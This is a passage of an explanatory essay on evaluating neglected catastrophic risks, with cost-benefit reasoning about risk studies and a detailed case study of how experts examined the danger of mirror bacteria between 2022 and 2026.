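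Some of the original figures may be too low. The 1 in 1,000 chance is only the threshold, so many serious risks would be more likely than that. A famine that killed billions would also be far worse than the loss of a year's output. Jehn and colleagues, summarizing a 2023 analysis by the philosopher David Thorstad, write that the cost-effectiveness of preventing existential risks depends strongly on the assumptions, but that more spending is probably worthwhile because the world spends so little now.

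The calculation also leaves out the harm a mistaken study can do. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the study wrongly finds a harmless retardant dangerous, and that the resulting ban costs $1 billion in new materials and extra fires. The expected loss of about $50 million is small compared with $280 million, but it cancels most of the $70 million and far exceeds the $3 million. So for the less probable risk, repeating a positive result before anyone acts on it may be more important than making the first study larger.

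### When many risks have the same claim

Anyone with a plausible story about a catastrophe could do the same calculation and ask for $2 million. Studying 1,000 such stories would cost $2 billion.

Anna can check whether the probabilities are believable for that many risks at once. A 0.8% chance of being serious, times 1 in 1,000, gives each candidate an 8 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. About 4,200 such candidates would add up to Ord's 1 in 30 chance for all unforeseen human-made dangers together, and only 125 would add up to a total of 1 in 1,000. Someone who can list 10,000 equally plausible candidates has therefore overestimated most of them.

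A limited budget raises the standard further. A funder with $20 million can pay for only ten of the 1,000 studies, so to be funded a study has to be among the ten best, which is much harder than being worth more than it costs. Choosing the ten by their estimated benefits would also favour the studies whose benefits are most overestimated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

It would be better to screen the candidates with a cheaper test before doing full studies. Suppose a $20,000 test flags 90% of serious risks and clears 95% of the others. Testing all 1,000 candidates costs $20 million. The test flags about 57, and their chance of being serious rises from 0.8% to about 13%. Full studies of those 57 cost another $114 million. The programme costs about $134 million in total instead of $2 billion, and gives up a tenth of the expected benefit.

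For the retardant, the test could be to grow plankton in iron-poor water with and without the compound. If the plankton take up iron equally well at concentrations far above any the sea could reach, the essay's mechanism fails and Anna can stop. If they take up less, the next step is to measure how much of the compound is in the ocean and how long it lasts there. Anyone paying for that should first decide which results would lead them to act, because a study that couldn't change anyone's decision has no value in this calculation.

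Ordinary grant programmes may be reluctant to fund even the cheap test, since it would probably find nothing and produce a dull paper. Private donors can take that chance more easily, and philanthropists have already funded research on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

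## Having a neglected risk examined: the case of mirror bacteria

Anna can test the essay's mechanism by growing plankton in a laboratory. Some feared catastrophes can't be tested this way, because a full test would create the danger. The alternative is to ask experts from every relevant field to find a flaw in the argument. Scientists did this between 2022 and 2024 for mirror bacteria, which would be the simplest form of mirror life to make. Experts had neglected the danger for three decades, and several of the scientists who examined it had wanted to build mirror bacteria.

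### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules in living things are chiral, which means they have two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. By itself it would work just as well as the bacterium it copied, because its parts would fit one another. Evolution couldn't produce one, because swapping a few molecules at a time would cripple the cell. Somebody would have to make it.

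The worry is that immune systems might respond poorly to mirror bacteria. James Smith directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that works on the risk. In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he compares the immune system's receptors to right-handed gloves. The body's first line of defence recognizes molecules that many bacteria share, such as the protein in their tails, and the mirror versions would fit its receptors badly. That first response also helps to trigger the second, in which the body makes antibodies against a particular invader. To make them, the body usually has to cut up the invader's proteins, and its enzymes have trouble cutting mirror proteins.

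Some experimental evidence supports this. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (McCarty and Moorhouse, 2024) reports that mice injected with mirror proteins made no detectable antibodies, while mice injected with the ordinary versions did. Rare genetic disorders give a rough idea of the consequences. About 40% of people with either of two genetic defects in the immune system's first line of defence die before adulthood, despite vaccines and antibiotics.

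Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to consume them. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues concluded in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that they could not rule out a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and killing a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

### Thirty years of passing mentions

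In 1992, researchers in California built an HIV enzyme in both its natural form and its mirror form, which was one of the first large mirror molecules. Two chemists at Purdue University, James Brewster and Michael Laskowski, responded with a letter that contained the main idea of the later warning: "Escaped enantio-life would have a built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life." They advised anyone hoping to make such life to think about this in detail first. In 2010, the magazine *Wired* noted that a mirror microbe capable of photosynthesis could wipe out life as we know it.

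Synthetic biologists didn't seriously weigh these warnings at the time, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days in Virginia to suggest exciting, high-risk projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalls John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute. The attendees recommended funding several research groups, and McCarty and Moorhouse note that the foundation awarded $3 million that year to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Glass says that nobody had seriously examined the immune system problem, although the word "safely" suggests that somebody had thought about accidents.

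A few people had mentioned the danger of mirror bacteria, but nobody had studied it. Scientists had set it aside because the technology seemed remote. That made the danger less urgent to study, but it wasn't evidence that the bacteria would be harmless.

### Why nobody looked

David Relman, an infectious disease specialist at Stanford, says that 20 years ago the danger was "almost a solely theoretical argument". That explains the silence after 1992 well, since researchers had made only one mirror protein and a living cell needs a great many. It explains the silence in 2019 less well, because workshop participants that year thought the goal was close enough to fund.

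Glass puts more weight on the separation between fields. Chemists didn't know how far biologists had come in building ordinary cells from scratch, and biologists didn't know that chemists were making ever larger mirror molecules. The chemist and Nobel laureate Jack Szostak explains in *The story of mirror life* (2025) that progress in both fields will eventually make a mirror cell possible. The separation probably also made mirror life seem further off than it was, because someone who followed only one field would have missed the progress in the other.

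Glass also recalls that the 2019 workshop included no immunologist or infectious disease specialist. Smith told 80,000 Hours much the same and added that there were no ecologists. But Smith joined the work in 2024 and seems to be relying partly on what Glass told him, so their accounts shouldn't count as independent. The list of participants could show whether they are right.

Enthusiasm for the project is well documented, both in later recollections and in statements from the time. McCarty and Moorhouse quote the long-term goal of Michael Kay's laboratory at the University of Utah, which was to make a mirror ribosome (the part of a cell that builds proteins) as a step towards a whole mirror organism. They also quote the Stanford chemist Eric Kool, who wrote on his website that with $1 billion he would assemble a team to build mirror life, and that it "would be fun".

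It is harder to show that enthusiasm kept people from seeing the danger, and Ornes says only that it may have. The synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who shared the 2019 grant, says she is embarrassed that she wasn't the first to raise the risks. She may have been reluctant to see them or may not have known enough immunology. None of the participants Ornes quotes says that anyone kept quiet out of fear.

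Having an immunologist at the 2019 workshop might not have been enough to identify the risk, because an immunologist's first reaction could have reassured the other participants. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, wasn't worried when he first heard about mirror life in 2024. He knew that the body can make antibodies against any shape, and thought, "Who cares if it's a mirror?" He changed his mind only after he looked at the steps that come before antibodies.

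### What the silence of 2019 was worth

Suppose that in 2019 an outsider was 10% confident that mirror bacteria would be a worldwide danger if anyone made them, and then heard that 30 specialists had spent days discussing the idea at a workshop without raising an alarm. Suppose also that the four chances used for the retardant (noticing, examining, publishing and reaching the outsider) were 10%, 50%, 80% and 90%. A true warning would then reach the outsider only 3.6% of the time. If the chance of a false warning was 1%, the specialists' silence should have lowered the outsider's confidence from 10% to 9.8%.

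If the right mix of experts had raised the chance of noticing a danger to 60%, and the chance of a false warning to 5%, the same silence would have lowered the probability that mirror bacteria are dangerous to 8.4%. The workshop's decision to recommend funding adds little evidence, because the participants were looking for exciting science and would probably have recommended funding whether or not mirror bacteria were dangerous.

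A good literature search would have been more useful, because it could have turned up the 1992 letter. Two chemists' remarks about immunity would have given the outsider a precise question to ask an immunologist, though they were not strong evidence of danger.

The public record looked much the same in 2023, although several leading scientists were by then privately worried and still checking the argument. Someone who dismissed the risk that year because experts hadn't spoken up would have mistaken their silence for a lack of concern.

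### How the examination worked

The funder Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) began compiling files on catastrophic biological risks around 2016, and a staff member suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 it began funding MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt's work on biosecurity, including mirror life. The more Esvelt read, the more worried he became, but he wasn't an expert in most of the fields involved. In February 2022 he described his concerns to Relman at a restaurant near Washington, hoping to hear that he had missed something.

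Relman couldn't reassure him and took the argument to ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists he knew, also hoping that someone would find a flaw, but nobody did. "Something about it was new to every person," he told Ornes, which is good evidence that these experts hadn't already considered the danger and rejected it.

In late 2023 and early 2024 the enquiry became more formal. Relman, Szostak and others presented experts with the hypothesis that mirror cells would pose an existential threat, and asked them to refute it. Glass first thought it couldn't be real. As he went through the arguments and counterarguments, he began to fear that his 20 years of work could contribute to a catastrophe. He and Szostak later led the group that published the paper in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. The paper's 38 authors came from nine countries, and The Sainsbury Laboratory's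 *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"* lists their fields, which range from plant pathology to planetary science.

People such as Adamala, Kay and Glass knew the technology well and had reasons to hope the danger was imaginary. Their change of mind is therefore stronger evidence of the danger than the agreement of people who already worked on catastrophic risks.

The group's failure to refute the danger is harder to weigh. Suppose that if mirror bacteria were harmless, the examiners would have had a 60% chance of finding out why, and that if the bacteria were dangerous, the examiners would have had a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that they were harmless. Their failure to find a flaw would then raise the outsider's confidence in the danger from 10% to 21%. But if the reason mirror bacteria are harmless would show up only in experiments, the chance of finding it by argument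 might be 20%, and the failure would raise the outsider's confidence only to 12%.

Which figure is better depends on the step in the argument. Reasoning is enough to show that ordinary viruses couldn't reproduce in a mirror cell, because the cell couldn't read their genes. Reasoning is much less reliable for predicting how a new organism would fare in soil, and Smith himself calls those dynamics too complex to reason about confidently.

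The 38 signers are also a selected sample. Adamala and colleagues write that most of them were sceptical at first, but they don't report how many experts heard the argument and stayed sceptical. The 38 would be nearly everyone if the organizers approached 40 people, but fewer than one in ten if they approached 400.

### Objections and the difficulty of testing

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he argues that a mirror bacterium would be "at a gross competitive disadvantage" and wouldn't survive well. In 2026 he told Ornes that the threat to humanity was "about position 382 on my list", but he also wanted more study because so much is unknown.

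Adamala and colleagues accept Ellington's point that a mirror bacterium might grow slowly, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it, but they think a lack of predators could make up for this. Smith adds that it wouldn't need to outcompete everything else. People inhale about a million bacteria a day, so if 1% of those were mirror bacteria, everyone would inhale 10,000 of them a day. Ellington's objection would therefore be decisive if mirror bacteria couldn't maintain even a small population outside a laboratory, but much weaker if they could.

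Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, objects mainly to the timing and possible restrictions. He says mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science", and wants people to distinguish them from mirror molecules, which could become useful drugs. Adamala and colleagues agree with much of this. They wrote that mirror life was probably at least a decade away, and recommended no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules.

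The main disagreement is about mirror ribosomes. Adamala thinks that going from a mirror ribosome to a living cell would be fairly straightforward, so research should stop before anyone makes one. Zhu thinks there is a fundamental gap between a ribosome and a living organism, and that mirror ribosomes could produce medicines more efficiently than chemistry does. He has a professional interest in being allowed to make them, but he could still be right about the gap.

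Other critics point out that some sugars on the surfaces of cells, including those of pathogens, exist in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system recognizes both. This is a good reason to doubt that mirror bacteria would be invisible to the immune system. The *Science* paper says that they would probably evade "many" immune mechanisms, so the objection conflicts less with the paper than with some public statements, such as Szostak's prediction in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that they would escape immune surveillance "completely or almost completely".

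Researchers can't settle these questions by releasing a mirror bacterium, but they can safely test parts of the argument, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. They can also test mirror-image antibiotics on ordinary bacteria, which should respond exactly as mirror bacteria would to the ordinary drugs. McCarty and Moorhouse report that mirror versions of penicillin and several other antibiotics don't kill ordinary bacteria, so the ordinary drugs shouldn't kill mirror bacteria.

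These tests can show whether one defence would work, but they can't show that people would be safe overall. Smith also points out that "mirror bacteria" covers a whole class of possible organisms, so showing that one is safe wouldn't show that the others are. That is a fair point, but it weakens Esvelt's remark that nobody has taken "a meaningful swing" at the hypothesis, because the lack of a refutation isn't much evidence for a claim that hardly any feasible experiment could refute.

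However, someone who thinks the danger is only 5% likely to be real could still accept the case against making mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues argue that the benefits are small, because chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways, while a release might be irreversible. Smith adds that scientists who stop can start again if new evidence is reassuring.

### Where matters stood in late 2026

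Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. According to BBC Science Focus, chemists can't yet make mirror versions of the most complex structures in a cell, and biologists haven't built even an ordinary self-replicating cell from scratch. Most estimates put mirror life 10 to 30 years away, though Smith says that the geneticist George Church thinks it could take only a couple of years.

Official bodies took up the warning quickly. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other major funders announced that they wouldn't fund research leading to a mirror microbe. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief on the risks, noting that progress with mirror molecules could make a mirror microbe cheaper to create. In July *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation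 of Mirror Life* (2026), from the research organization RAND, argued that prevention is the only reliable defence. RAND's *A Policymaker’s Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), published in November, explains the science and the risks to officials who may never have heard of them.

These five responses show that institutions take the argument seriously, but they are not five separate confirmations that it is correct, because several probably rest largely on the 2024 analysis. RAND funded its November guide itself, but one of the guide's five authors, Matthew Nicotra, had also signed the *Science* paper. A German biological safety committee's review may be stronger evidence, since Smith says the committee looked into the issue and reaffirmed the main assessments.

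Experts no longer neglect mirror bacteria in their publications. But in November 2025 Smith estimated that only about ten people worked on the risk full-time, so someone choosing a career could still reasonably call it neglected.

### How to choose the examiners

If Anna wanted a similar examination of the retardant, she should start with the steps of the argument rather than a list of eminent scientists, and find someone for each step who could show that it fails. She would need a wastewater engineer for the route to the sea, a marine chemist for the breakdown, a plankton biologist for the iron, and a fisheries scientist for the food supply. They should also explain their steps to one another, since the chemists and biologists working towards mirror life each lacked knowledge that the other group had.

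She should ask them to refute the argument, and pay them the same whatever they conclude. A request for general comments would mostly bring in first reactions, and Hand's shows how misleading those can be. First reactions are still worth recording, so before the examiners confer, each should write down privately how likely the danger seems and which step of the argument looks weakest, then do so again at the end. A table of every examiner's figures before and after would show how far each moved, which would add to a useful but general summary such as "Most of us were sceptical". The table should include people who withdrew or stayed unconvinced.

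Some examiners should have something to lose if the danger is real, as Adamala and Glass did, because they will look hard for a flaw in the argument. For the retardant, that could be a chemist from the manufacturer. Others should have no stake in either answer, and someone other than Anna should choose them. The mirror bacteria group was weaker on independence. Open Philanthropy had paid for Esvelt's early work, and one of its scientists accompanied Relman when he went to persuade Glass to consider the danger. J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* states that the institute and the staff involved received no funding for the research. That eases the concern about money, but everyone who signed the paper had accepted its conclusion.

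The published report should therefore include the best remaining objections, preferably in the words of the people who hold them. Adamala and colleagues invited counterarguments, and McCarty and Moorhouse found "may" and "possible" hundreds of times in the technical report, but a short dissent by someone like Ellington would have been more informative than further qualifications.

If the examiners find a fatal flaw, they should publish that too. Smith guesses that about one in 100 strange warnings deserves serious concern. If he is roughly right, most examinations will end in a dull rejection, and unless somebody writes it down, the next person to search will find no record of it. Neither the mirror bacteria enquiry nor the famous cases of ignored warnings show that neglected dangers are usually real.

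Before any of this, Anna should consider whether publication could help someone cause the harm. The mirror bacteria group worried about giving ideas to people who wanted to kill on a huge scale. It published because, as Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* summarizes the technical report, well-meaning research would probably have led to mirror life eventually if nobody had objected. That reasoning is much weaker for a weapon that nobody is on course to build, because a warning might do more to spread the idea than to prevent the weapon. The examiners should then begin in private and consult security specialists before they publish. Writing about the retardant carries little of this risk, because factories already make it and the essay has already described the mechanism.
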